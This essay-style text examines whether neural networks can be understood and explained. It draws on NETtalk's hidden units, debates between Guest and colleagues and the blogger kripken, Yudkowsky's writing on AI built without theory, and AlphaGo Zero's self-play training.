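| Sound | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" in "bake" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| "e" in "Pete" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| "b" in "bet" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "d" in "deb" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

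In network A, unit 1 is a vowel detector and unit 2 separates the two sounds within each pair. In network B, both units help with both distinctions. Yet if each sound is a point on a graph with one axis per unit, the distances between the points are the same in both networks. The two vowels are 0.2 apart, and so are the two consonants, while "bake" and "bet" are 0.6 apart. A clustering procedure that uses only these distances finds the same groups in both networks, although no unit in B matches a unit in A.

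Nobody had programmed the hidden units to separate vowels from consonants, but the output code that Sejnowski and Rosenberg designed makes the separation less surprising. The code had three units for the height of a vowel, and every vowel used at least one of them, whereas almost no consonant did. The network therefore had to learn to produce different outputs for vowels and consonants, and it could do so only through the hidden layer. The groupings within the vowels are better evidence that the network learned something the designers had not put in, because the output code described sounds and the network grouped the vowels by letter.

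Clustering also shows only that the hidden layer contains a distinction. An ablation could test whether the network uses it. If the vowel unit's activity matters in the way its label suggests, disabling the unit should cause more errors on vowels than on consonants. The noise experiment could not test this because it changed all the weights together. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded from it that no single unit or connection was essential, which suggests that disabling one unit might cause only slight damage.

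### Is a network a theory?

Psychologists had another reason to care about these difficulties. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published a network that read single words aloud, and offered it as a model of how people do it. NETtalk's designers, by contrast, had said their network was too simple to be a good model of how children learn to read. Children can already talk when they start, for instance, and know what the words mean.

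McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that connectionist networks are neither theories of human thought nor simulations of theories. Simulating a theory requires having one first. Suppose a psychologist claims that people read aloud by applying certain rules, and writes a program that applies them. If the program makes the same errors as people, this supports the claim. A psychologist who trains a network to read aloud may have no claim about how people do it. If the network makes the same errors as people, the psychologist has two systems that behave alike and still needs to explain both.

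The psychologist also needs to know why the network succeeded. The cause could be an idea about reading that the psychologist built into it, the number of hidden units, the choice of training words or some detail of the learning rule. Lenat had a similar problem when he credited AM's heuristics with discoveries that owed a lot to LISP. The problem is worse with NETtalk, because three runs gave three different sets of weights. If the trained network were the theory, there would be three theories of pronunciation, and their performance would not show which one was true of people.

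McCloskey thought psychologists could study networks as a step towards a theory, much as they study animals to learn about people. Green later asked, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, what connectionist models are if they are not theories in the usual scientific sense, and why psychologists should pay attention to them.

Seidenberg replied to this kind of criticism in 1993. According to Goldsmith (1998), he borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory systematically accounts for the findings in one area, such as a set of rules that fits how people read words. An explanatory theory derives the findings from more general principles that the theorist has independent reasons to accept. Seidenberg thought connectionism could supply such principles, including facts about how networks learn. On this view,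 the principles are the theory, and the trained network helps people work out their consequences. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, had already made a similar case for modelling.

The network NETtalk took longer to learn the soft "c" in "city" than the hard "c" in "cat", as children do. The hard "c" occurred about twice as often in the training words, and a network that changes its weights after every word gets more practice with common patterns. This principle also applies to other letters and other tasks, and designers can use it to explain the delay without knowing what any hidden unit does.

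The example also shows how limited such an explanation can be. Almost any system that learns from examples would learn a rarer pattern more slowly, so the result gives little reason to think that people learn as NETtalk does. It also does not explain how the trained network tells a hard "c" from a soft one. In Thompson's terms, it explains the ability by how it came about, not by how the parts produce it. Seidenberg's reply is a good defence of connectionism as a source of psychological theories, but McCloskey is still right that training a network to do something does not explain how the network does it.

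### Emergence

Connectionists often say that an ability emerges from the interaction of many simple units. McClelland and his colleagues' *Commentary on Anderson and Lebiere* describes even symbolic thought as an emergent phenomenon that symbolic models can sometimes approximate. Such a statement may be true without explaining much. We can test it with McDermott's trick of renaming procedures. If replacing "it emerges" with "it appears during training and we don't know how" loses no information, the word only marks a gap in the explanation.

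Smolensky proposed a mechanism in which the units of a network together satisfy many soft constraints. A soft constraint is a numerical push towards an answer that other pushes can outweigh. The network can look as if it follows hard rules, but because it contains none, its behaviour will typically depart from them in places. Researchers can look for these departures. A program with an explicit rule should apply it in every case that meets the conditions, while a network may break the rule when enough other constraints oppose it.

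Early in its training, NETtalk babbled, using the same vowel sound for every vowel and the same consonant sound for every consonant. It produced something like words only later. A likely explanation is that the difference between vowels and consonants matters in nearly every word, so backpropagation reduces that part of the error quickly. The difference between one vowel and another matters less often. Given this explanation, calling the babbling stage emergent adds only that no one planned it. If the explanation is correct, making one vowel rarer in the training words should delay when the network learns to distinguish it from the others.

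Schoeman (2024), in *Epistemic Opacity*, argues that the difficulty of understanding neural networks is itself an emergent property. He compares networks with brains and suggests that opacity may be expected in complex systems of this kind. He counts a property as emergent if scientists find it hard to explain satisfactorily and it is not an aggregate of the parts. The weight of a bag of apples is an aggregate because it stays the same however the apples are arranged, whereas a network's ability to pronounce English depends on how its units connect.

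A system can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. The hand-built network that computes exclusive or also depends on how its units connect, yet its designer can explain it completely. Cummins saw dependence on organisation as a reason to expect an interesting functional analysis. The other criterion depends on what people have worked out as well as on the system. If someone works out how a network pronounces "c", the explanation becomes available although nothing in the network has changed. Schoeman may be right that brains and networks are hard to understand for similar reasons. But describing the difficulty as emergent doesn't show that it is permanent, and researchers can read every weight in a network or train it again from the same starting point, which they cannot do with a brain.

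### McCarthy's prediction

John McCarthy, the designer of LISP and one of the founders of AI, spent most of his career trying to express common sense in logic. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* (Communications of the ACM), the computer scientist Walid Saba credits him with predicting, on several occasions, that methods such as neural networks or simulated evolution might produce some kind of AI, but that even its designers would not understand how it worked.

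In an earlier version of *From Here to Human-Level AI*, the 2007 article that Saba cites, McCarthy described two approaches he expected to succeed eventually. Researchers could learn enough about the human intellect to simulate it, or they could understand the problems the world presents and write programs to solve them. Both begin with understanding, so neither is the approach Saba describes.

In lecture slides from March 2004, McCarthy wrote that if the logical approach succeeded, researchers would have learned how to represent the information needed to achieve goals. He added that a learning or evolutionary system "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding."

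This is milder than Saba's version. McCarthy wrote "might", and he meant understanding how to represent information about the world, which is a little different from understanding how a particular machine works. A researcher could know in detail how one network stores facts about dogs and still have no general theory of common sense. The two are still related, because a designer with no idea how to represent the information could not have put it into the system deliberately. Rosenblatt had made much the same point in the 1950s, but he saw it as an advantage.

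The slides also show that McCarthy thought approaches based on biology, including neural nets, should work eventually if they became more general. But he answered no to the question of whether bigger neural nets would be enough, so he was not predicting today's networks in particular. Networks have since become far bigger and more capable, though new architectures and training methods also contributed to their capability.

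Saba goes further than McCarthy and calls deep networks "utterly unexplainable". He argues that a network breaks its input into tiny features with no meaning of their own, so no one can ever explain the output in terms of the original parts. NETtalk is evidence against this, because its designers found a vowel unit and meaningful groups of sounds even though the network was distributed. Smolensky's method for representing "John loves Mary" is another counterexample, because John's pattern can be recovered from units that each encode both people. Distributed representations make explanation harder, but Saba has not shown that they make it impossible.

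### Do we know how networks work because we built them?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that we know how neural networks work "because we designed and built them", and that we also know what the networks are for and what mathematical function their designers want them to approximate. They compare talk of black boxes to the belief that the human mind is beyond understanding, and say that companies use such talk to sell AI. They add that every computational system, even a pendulum, sometimes behaves in ways that people cannot predict or control, but that experts can still understand it.

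The blogger kripken based a reply on Marr's three levels. Designers know the top level, the task, because they chose it, and the bottom level, the arithmetic, because they wrote it. They don't know the middle level, the algorithm, which nobody chose. Gyges similarly says that someone had to write the code for the network and its training, but no one wrote the solution that training finds.

kripken is right on the facts. Guest and colleagues establish that designers have two of the four kinds of knowledge separated using the exclusive-or networks: what the parts are and how the system came to exist. Designers also know what the whole system is for. But they can know all this without knowing what a given hidden unit does or why the units together produce the ability. NETtalk's designers had all the knowledge that Guest and colleagues list, but still needed a cluster analysis to learn that their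 network grouped vowels by letter. The argument that designers understand a system because they built it works better for a symbolic program, whose designer at least had a purpose in mind for each rule.

In a passage that kripken quotes, Guest and colleagues point out that each unit does almost the same calculation as logistic regression, a statistical method that everyone agrees is well understood. They ask why understanding one unit should not amount to understanding thousands. It does not because networks built from the same kind of unit can carry out different algorithms, as the two exclusive-or networks do. kripken makes the same point with billiard balls. Physicists who knew how individual particles collide still had a lot to learn from statistical mechanics, which describes how large numbers of them behave.

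Guest and colleagues also claim that neural networks can only provide correlations. kripken replies that networks can in principle carry out any algorithm if they are large enough and run repeatedly, but admits that nobody knows how many of those algorithms networks can learn through training. Exclusive or is a simpler counterexample. Neither input is correlated with the output, since the output is on in half the cases whether that input is on or off, yet a small network gets every case right. Guest and colleagues could say that the output is correlated with the combination of inputs, but then almost any regular relationship would count as a correlation, and the claim would no longer specify what networks cannot do.

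kripken concedes slightly too much about the top level. Designers know which function they want, but they may not know which function they have got. The 1,000 common words gave NETtalk a target for each of those words and none for the rest of English. The network nevertheless produced some pronunciation for all 20,012 words in the dictionary, and about 23 per cent of the sounds were wrong. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had to run it to find out which function it actually computed.

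The two sides come closest when they discuss data. Guest and colleagues accept that we do not understand the data "compressed or stored" inside a model, and they compare networks to databases. kripken answers that there are many ways to compress data, and that each is an algorithm. For example, a chess network might reduce every position to a piece count, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. Two positions with the same pieces would then look identical to it, however different the threats. Someone who wants to know what such a network has stored must therefore find out how it stores it. NETtalk's weights, about 80,000 bits, could reproduce much of what a dictionary of nearly two million bits provided, and how they did so is unexplained. By accepting that the compressed contents are unknown, Guest and colleagues concede most of what their opponents mean.

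They are right to reject some of the conclusions that people draw from opacity. Failure to predict a neural network's behavior does not show that its mechanism is mysterious, any more than it does for a pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from it. kripken agrees that people should not infer that a network might be conscious because nobody can explain it. Neither side thinks that the unknown part is beyond investigation.

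The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "understanding", and kripken accepts that Guest and colleagues use it in a legitimate sense. But the knowledge designers lack has practical value. If a chess program looks only three moves ahead, an opponent who knows this can prepare a threat that takes four. The rules of chess and the computer's circuit diagram would not reveal that weakness, nor would the training code if the program were a trained network.

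## The claim that connectionism succeeded by having no wrong theory

Neural networks have done things that no hand-written program could do, although their designers could not say how. One explanation is that symbolic designers were following a wrong global theory of intelligence, which led them away from designs that would have worked, while connectionists had no such theory to mislead them. The argument has six steps:

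1. Researchers use a global theory of intelligence to decide which designs to try.
2. The global theories behind symbolic AI were wrong.
3. Researchers who follow a wrong theory pass over designs that would have worked.
4. Connectionists did not impose a global theory on their networks.
5. Training could therefore find partial solutions that symbolic designers had passed over.
6. Connectionists had no correct theory either, so their successes stayed limited.

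Much of the material for this argument comes from Yudkowsky's 2002 paper on levels of organization. He believed that researchers had chosen their designs based on mistaken ideas about what intelligence is, and that this had held back the whole field. But he accused the connectionists of the same fault.

Having no wrong theory can at most remove an obstacle, so the argument needs something else, such as training, to explain why connectionism succeeded. It is easy to misread the argument as saying that ignorance itself caused the success. Yudkowsky's blog post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) opens with a conversation in which a man praises neural networks because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky replies that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so it cannot be what makes the network work better.

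### What a wrong theory rules out

Researchers seem to have chosen designs by following general theories. Dreyfus and Dreyfus traced the physical symbol system hypothesis to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had claimed that the mind pictures facts by combining elements the way the world does. By the Dreyfuses' account, Newell and Simon turned this idea into an empirical claim and based a research programme on it. Researchers whose intuition was to model the brain rather than the mind's symbols built networks.

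Taken literally, though, the hypothesis ruled out almost nothing. An ordinary computer is a symbol system, and it can run a neural network. The hypothesis narrowed the search only because people took it as advice about what to work on.

Funding can also narrow a search, since a design may go untried because nobody will pay for it, even if its supporters have a good theory. Papert (1988) began his essay on the two traditions with a fable about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, who built models of intelligence from different materials. They were equally successful and got on well until the early 1960s, when a new monarch appeared with more money than anyone had seen.

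Yudkowsky's main example of a harmful theory was the assumption that general intelligence does not need senses. He thought the first AI researchers should have worked out what sight and hearing contribute to human thought and then looked for something simpler that could do the same job. Instead, they left out the senses without replacing them. He also warned that a component can look dispensable when it isn't. Studies of brain damage suggest that brain circuitry that seems to serve only for recognising faces may also help people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise. A designer who left it out as a human peculiarity might lose that ability to learn as well.

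He pointed out that if "we tried it and it didn't work" is an argument against intelligence without senses, it is equally an argument against intelligence that cannot walk on two legs. When a program has many faults, its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. The same caution applies to the claim that symbolic AI's theories were wrong. The later additions to Soar show that its designers' account was incomplete, but no number of failed programs could refute Newell and Simon's basic claim, because someone might still find the right way to organise a symbol system.

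A theory can also lead designers to add a component that hinders the system. Yudkowsky imagined a machine in a simulated world of billiard balls that needs the concept of five. The programmer could write a detector that counts the balls in a group and reports the number. The detector would solve many problems immediately, but it could not count five groups of balls unless the programmer had thought of that case, and it could not count five events or five of the machine's own thoughts.

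Yudkowsky preferred a slower method that the machine could put together from simpler concepts. It would remember one group of five things, pair each of them with a thing in the new group, and check that nothing was left over on either side. This works for anything the machine can pair up, and it is easy to modify. Ignoring leftovers in the new group gives the concept "at least five", and ignoring leftovers in the remembered group gives "at most five". Comparing two new groups with each other gives "the same number as". By contrast, random changes to the detector's code would probably break it.

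This is an argument about design, not an experiment, but it explains how a component that does exactly what its designer intended could still hold a system back. Yudkowsky thought that successfully programming the wrong thing could do more harm than any number of programming failures, and that an AI developer's most important skill was "knowing what not to program".

Yudkowsky's own theory later illustrated how a theory can steer people away from a working design. He wrote that an AI needs sensory modalities, meaning senses with layers of feature detectors, each building on the one below. He advised programmers to start with a sense for billiard balls, a Go board or computer code, and to work out which features it should detect. Anyone who followed this advice would probably not have trained a large network on text alone, which is how researchers later produced fluent language models. Yudkowsky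 allowed that an AI's senses might be quite unlike ours, so a defender could count text as a modality. Even so, language models learn their own feature detectors, and he expected people to design them. This case is better evidence than the failures of symbolic AI, because here the working design exists.

A wrong global theory of intelligence does less harm to a narrow program than to a general one. MYCIN's designers needed to be right about infections, and DECtalk's about English spelling. Neither group needed a correct account of intelligence as a whole, and both programs worked. If NETtalk benefited from having no global theory, then MYCIN and DECtalk did too, so the benefit is no reason to prefer networks. The argument has to be about attempts to build general intelligence, and neither tradition succeeded at that in the 1980s and 1990s.

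### Physics envy

Yudkowsky called the search for one simple process that would explain intelligence "physics envy" and wrote that "simplicity is the grail of physics, not AI." Physicists win Nobel prizes for discovering an unknown layer beneath familiar things. AI researchers already know that their bottom layer is ones and zeros, and their job is to build something interesting out of it. Someone who learns that a bicycle consists of atoms still doesn't know which atoms to use to build one or where to put them.

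Yudkowsky thought connectionists had this fault as badly as anyone. Early enthusiasts advertised neural networks as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He replied that they should have claimed at most the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong because real neurons are so complicated. An earthworm's neurons also work in parallel, so parallelism cannot be what makes people intelligent. He listed "distributed parallelism" with logic and fuzziness among the single features of the mind that researchers had mistaken for the key to all of it.

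In his own view, intelligence comes from many specialised parts that depend on one another. He compared them to organs. Without a heart, the whole body stops working, rather than becoming slightly less efficient. If intelligence is like this, a project that supplies one part may achieve very little, even if that part is right.

Physics envy also discouraged people from reusing good ideas. EURISKO broke heuristics into pieces that the program could safely change. This method produced unusual results, but hardly anyone used it again, apparently not even Lenat in his next project. Yudkowsky thought the field had treated EURISKO as a failed hypothesis instead of a potential tool. He also suggested that few people reused the method because Lenat's source code was not open and nobody could quickly rebuild such a complicated system. Search trees, neural networks and semantic networks were popular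 partly because programmers could use them without building something else first. If so, connectionism spread partly because it was convenient, which is unrelated to whether it had a theory.

Marvin Minsky, himself an AI researcher, came to a similar conclusion. *Logical vs. Analogical* (Minsky, 1990) criticized both camps for seeking unified theories. Its introduction connects this search with the way engineers learn their subject. Students who have mastered Kirchhoff's laws, which relate the currents and voltages in any circuit, expect AI to have a few basic laws as well. Some hoped to find these in neural networks, while others believed that manipulating symbols was the only workable approach. Minsky thought AI would need many approaches. Papert, who had written *Perceptrons* with him, made a related complaint about the search for universal mechanisms.

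According to the six-step argument, symbolic designers went wrong because their theory was false. If Minsky was right, they went wrong instead because they wanted a single theory, and a better one would not have helped. Connectionists also wanted a single theory, so they had no advantage in this respect.

Whether connectionists had a global theory depends on what the theory was about. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, a message to a mailing list, defined connectionism as the belief that nobody can write intelligence as an explicit program, and that it "has to be caught in a neural net." This is a sweeping claim about how to obtain intelligence, not about what intelligence consists of. Someone who believes it need not have an opinion about whether a mind has a separate memory, planner or sense of sight, whereas a symbolic designer must have an opinion about planners to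 write one.

So connectionists did have a general theory, contrary to the argument, but it left open most of the questions a symbolic designer had to answer before writing any code. A designer who has answered fewer questions has had fewer chances to get one wrong, and this weaker claim is much more plausible than the original.

### Assumptions inside a network

Connectionists also had to make many smaller decisions, and these had consequences. Chandrasekaran, Goel and Allemang argued in 1988 that network architectures carry assumptions of their own. Researchers now call such assumptions inductive bias.

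The single unit that learned to recognise birds had at least two assumptions built in. Its three inputs (feathers, flying and eggs) can occur in eight combinations, and the training animals (robin, penguin, bat and turtle) covered four of them. A rule can label each of the other four combinations as bird or not bird, so 2⁴ = 16 different rules classify the training animals correctly. The unit can express only eight of these rules, whatever its weights are.

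Suppose the rule is that the penguin is a bird and the turtle is not, but an animal with none of the three features is a bird and an animal with feathers alone is not. A single unit can't learn this rule. The penguin and the turtle differ only in that the penguin has feathers, so the weight for feathers would have to be positive for that pair and negative for the other, and the unit has only one weight for feathers. Whoever chose a single unit excluded this rule before training started, perhaps without noticing. The rule is very odd, so the assumption did no harm here.

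The four animals do not determine which rule the unit should learn, because it could have expressed several others that fit them. Training produced "has feathers", but "has feathers and lays eggs" fits just as well. The unit expresses that second rule with weights of 2 for feathers, 0 for flying and 2 for eggs, and a bias of −3. If it had started with those numbers, it would have classified all four animals correctly and the delta rule would never have changed them. The unit learned "has feathers" because of its starting weights and the learning rule. Hidden units would not remove the problem, because a network with enough of them can express all sixteen rules, and something other than the four animals still has to select one.

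Some connectionist assumptions were wrong. In a network without hidden units, each input pushes the output in the same direction whatever the other inputs are. Exclusive or doesn't work that way, so no amount of training can make such a network compute it. Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave NETtalk a seven-character window, so it ignored everything more than three characters from the letter it was pronouncing. The assumption that more distant characters don't matter was also wrong, but it did much less damage, since a wider window improved the results only slightly.

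In the case of exclusive or, the wrong assumption ruled out every solution. NETtalk's wrong assumption ruled out the best solutions but left some good ones, which training could find. Connectionists therefore succeeded even with wrong assumptions when those assumptions left a good enough solution for training to find.

### Why training could find solutions

Training requires a system that can be improved a little at a time. Yudkowsky observed in 2002 that neural networks are much better suited to this than ordinary code. Flipping a random bit in a running program will often crash it, while a similar disturbance to a neural network usually makes its answers only slightly worse. He said that networks have smoother fitness landscapes. A fitness landscape is an imaginary map on which each point is a possible design and its height is how well that design works. On a smooth landscape, neighbouring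 designs work about equally well, so a learner can go uphill in small steps.

Suppose a unit with an S-shaped response should output 1, but its total input is 0, so it outputs 0.5. The backpropagation formula gives an error of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. Increasing the weight on one active input by 0.1 raises the total to 0.1 and the output to about 0.525, which reduces the error to about 0.113. The improvement is small, but the procedure can detect it and keep adjusting the weight in the same direction.

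Winston's rule that an animal is a bird if it flies and lays eggs can't be adjusted gradually, because each condition is either in the rule or not. If someone deletes "lays eggs", the rule classifies every bat as a bird, and the result doesn't indicate what to try next.

A rival explanation of connectionism's successes is that small changes can improve a network more easily than a symbolic program. This explanation doesn't depend on the designer's theory of intelligence. A symbolic program would be hard to improve this way even if its designer had no theory at all, and training might partly correct a network whose designer had a mistaken theory.

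Lenat's work offers some evidence, though not strong, about which explanation is better. Small changes to AM's mathematical concepts often worked, while small changes to heuristics almost always failed until he split each heuristic into slots. He had no correct theory of discovery in either case, so the notation probably made the difference. Yudkowsky cited the slots as a case where smoothing helped, although he admitted that calling it a smooth fitness landscape was probably "stretching the metaphor". This suggests that a designer without a theory makes no progress unless small changes can lead to small improvements.

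The tasks may also have helped. Yudkowsky listed things that come naturally to the brain's neural networks, including completing partial patterns, noticing similarities and sorting things into clusters. Computers are better at very precise calculation and at procedures with many sequential steps. Artificial networks share some of the brain's strengths. Pronouncing English words depends largely on recognising patterns of letters, so the task suited NETtalk. A network with the same lack of theory would have had more trouble with a long proof in logic, which GPS could do.

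Researchers had to discover how to train hidden units, but the six-step argument treats training as if it had always been available and designers only had to stop interfering. Backpropagation relies on correct mathematics, using the chain rule to calculate how each weight affects the error. Connectionists lacked a theory of intelligence, but they had a good theory of how to reduce a network's errors, which probably contributed more to their success than lacking a theory of intelligence did.

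### The limits of success without a theory

In *Patterns and intelligence*, an exchange with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished generic methods from general ones and classed neural networks, search trees and evolution as generic. People can apply a generic method to anything, but it usually solves only a tiny fraction of the special cases of a problem. AI researchers then mistake these cases for the whole problem. Evolution gets around its limitations only by using an enormous amount of computation.

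Yudkowsky illustrated the limit with the concept of red. He agreed that someone could easily train a neural network to detect red things by showing it examples of red and non-red things and correcting its answers. But people can also imagine a red lemon, changing only the colour and keeping the lemon's edges, texture and curved surface. Yudkowsky saw no obvious way to teach a network to do this. If the trainer rewarded it for making the picture as red as possible, it might learn to paint a flat red patch in the shape of a lemon, because that would be redder than a realistic red lemon.

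The problem he described was real, since a network will learn whatever scores best by the trainer's measure. But solving it required the right training signal, which researchers later found. Image generators trained on many captioned pictures can draw red lemons, and their designers did not first need a theory of how people imagine colours.

Yudkowsky's general statement of the limit was better than his example. In the 2002 paper he wrote that people could train neural networks on any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", meaning that the network can improve by steps small enough for the available computer. If computers become a million times faster, more problems may therefore come within reach, even if nobody has learned anything new about intelligence. The last step of the six-step argument depends on the contrary assumption that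 only a correct theory could extend what networks can do. Much larger networks have since become far more capable, which is strong evidence against that assumption.

By 2008 Yudkowsky was putting much more weight on understanding. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* lists five popular plans for building AI without it:

- Buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
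- Wait until the internet is so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
- Give a computer a huge number of common-sense facts.
- Scan a human brain and build a copy.
- Evolve an AI with an immense amount of computing power.

The list includes both connectionist and symbolic plans. Yudkowsky compared them all to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". He argued that someone who knows only that birds fly has to copy a bird to build a flying machine, while someone who understands lift can see how a machine could fly without being much like a bird.

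According to Yudkowsky, connectionists had for years criticised symbolic AI for not being parallel, fuzzy or emergent enough, but had never asked its designers to explain, step by step, how logical deductions would add up to intelligence. He argued that they could not ask this because they would have been open to "exactly the same criticism".

Symbolic designers could have met part of this demand. Newell and Simon could go through every step of a proof by GPS, and Laird and colleagues could trace how Soar chose a move in the eight puzzle. None of them could extend the explanation from those abilities to intelligence in general. Connectionists could not explain even their systems' particular abilities, at least not before they had studied the trained network. Yudkowsky was right that both camps failed his test, but the connectionists failed it at an earlier stage.

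He compared both symbolic and connectionist AI researchers to medieval alchemists, who memorised many things they could do with acid but had no idea why one recipe rather than another should produce the Philosopher's Stone. Once scientists understood atoms and molecules, the work became much easier and they could tell what was impossible. The comparison fits the claim that connectionism had only limited successes, because an alchemist who knew no chemistry could still discover useful reactions by trial and error but had no grounds for promising gold.

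One reader of the post objected that some systems are just a mass of details, and can be mastered only by mastering those details. The reader added that anyone relying on future insights should ask how often insights occur and how many AI would need, and did not find the record encouraging. If intelligence is partly a mass of details, training may succeed because it can absorb details that no designer would ever finish writing down. This would explain connectionism's success without supposing that symbolic theories were false, since they could have been true but far too incomplete.

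Another reader complained that Yudkowsky was attacking old targets. This reader wrote that "neural networks" had for a while been a stand-in name for statistical learning, but that serious researchers had since realised they needed to study statistical learning explicitly. In a reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, the writer largely agreed, and praised statistical learning because its researchers can often state abstractly what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. The writer reserved criticism for people with plans for "true AI", many of whom still believed that mysterious algorithms could work.

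That reply allows for a designer who has a correct theory of learning but no theory of intelligence, right or wrong. The six-step argument leaves out this possibility.

### What Yudkowsky expected

Critics have since said that Yudkowsky expected symbolic AI to produce general intelligence and had to change his mind when deep learning overtook it. His early writing does not support the first part of this account. In 1998 he called classical AI and connectionism "flat wrong". In *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave "a resounding 'No'" when addressing which of the two his design belonged to, and he regarded the choice as a false dichotomy that had helped to cripple the field. In 2002 he called semantic networks, a standard symbolic tool, poisonous to AI research.

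The critics have a stronger case if they mean that Yudkowsky expected people to design intelligence deliberately. In 1998 he wrote that thought had to be programmed by hand, with a lot of hard work. He soon softened this view, denying in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that programmers could specify an AI's thoughts directly. In the 2002 paper, the machine learns its concepts from experience, but programmers would still design the senses and the machinery for forming concepts, and would need to know what each part was for. In the conversation that opens the 2008 post, he answers "emphatically not" when asked whether he is using neural networks.

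The 2008 post is less definite about what was possible. Yudkowsky conceded that people who believed they could build AI without understanding it were "not necessarily" wrong. He thought copying a brain would eventually work, and so would evolution, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not extend this concession to running neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain, the plan on his list that most resembles what companies later did. But he did not call that plan impossible or give odds, so the post contains no failed prediction that deep learning could not work. Still, a reader who relied on the post would not have expected deep learning to get as far as it has.

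Yudkowsky came to accept that people could build very capable AI without a theory of intelligence, but he still thought they shouldn't try. In a 2023 talk and a 2025 book with Nate Soares, he argued that companies were making such systems without anyone understanding how they worked, and that this was extremely dangerous. He had already given the reason in 2008. When the man in the conversation suggests building AI without understanding it, Yudkowsky replies that even if this succeeded, nobody could predict a good outcome.

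## What happened when designers' theories were taken out

If wrong theories held AI back, a program should improve when its designers remove their own ideas from it. Board games are a good test of this because researchers have built programs for the same game with and without human knowledge and played them against each other.

### Chess programs with hand-written knowledge

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs kept improving on much the same design for another twenty years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the components of Stockfish 8, one of the best of these programs. To evaluate a position, Stockfish measured features that people had chosen, such as the pieces on each side, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns.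 It combined these features in a weighted sum, like the single unit in the bird example. The programmers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, which is a form of learning.

Stockfish looked ahead with alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. The programmers added shortcuts such as null-move pruning, and they knew what it was for, why it worked and when it would fail. Stockfish searched a position as if the player had passed, which the rules of chess forbid. Passing is nearly always worse than the best legal move. If the player would still be doing very well after passing, a real move should do at least as well, so Stockfish cut the search short. This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where every legal move does harm, so Stockfish used simple tests to avoid the shortcut in positions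 where zugzwang was likely.

Like MYCIN's designers, the people who built these programs needed to be right about only one subject, and they were right enough for the programs to beat every human player. The same approach failed in Go. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a reliable formula for judging who was winning. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found successful heuristics for the game. Before 2015, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs.

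### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, first learned to predict human moves from about 160,000 games played on an online server, then improved by playing against itself. Its designers also chose certain facts to calculate and give it as inputs, such as whether a ladder (a chase across the board) would succeed. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed both the human games and these extra inputs to make AlphaGo Zero.

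| Program | Learned from human games | Hand-made inputs | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes, at the start | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training; a larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 after forty days |

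AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√T / (1 + N)

where Q is the average estimate for the positions it has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the number of times it has tried all the moves together, and c is a constant.

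Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A eight times, with an average value of 0.5, and move B once, with an average of 0.4. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3. Move A scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.7, and move B scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.85. The search therefore tries B next, although A has the higher average so far.

After 1,600 of these trials, the program plays a move, favouring those it has tried most. When the game is over, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

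(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the probability that came out of the search. The first part makes the network better at judging who is winning. The second makes it favour the moves that the search favoured. Because the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, the network always has a stronger player to imitate.

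The designers could explain what every term in the search formula does. For example, P directs the search towards promising moves, and dividing by 1 + N stops it from trying the same move for ever. But they could not explain how the network computed P. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a symbolic search program with a learned component for the part that Go programmers had never managed to write well.

### With and without human games

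To find out whether human games helped, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting what professionals would play. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

This comparison held the network's design fixed, but not the amount of data. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, about thirty times as many as were in the collection of human games that the first AlphaGo used. The networks were also trained to do different things, one to copy people and the other to win. The result shows that imitating experts was a worse way to train, but not that the experts had false beliefs about Go.

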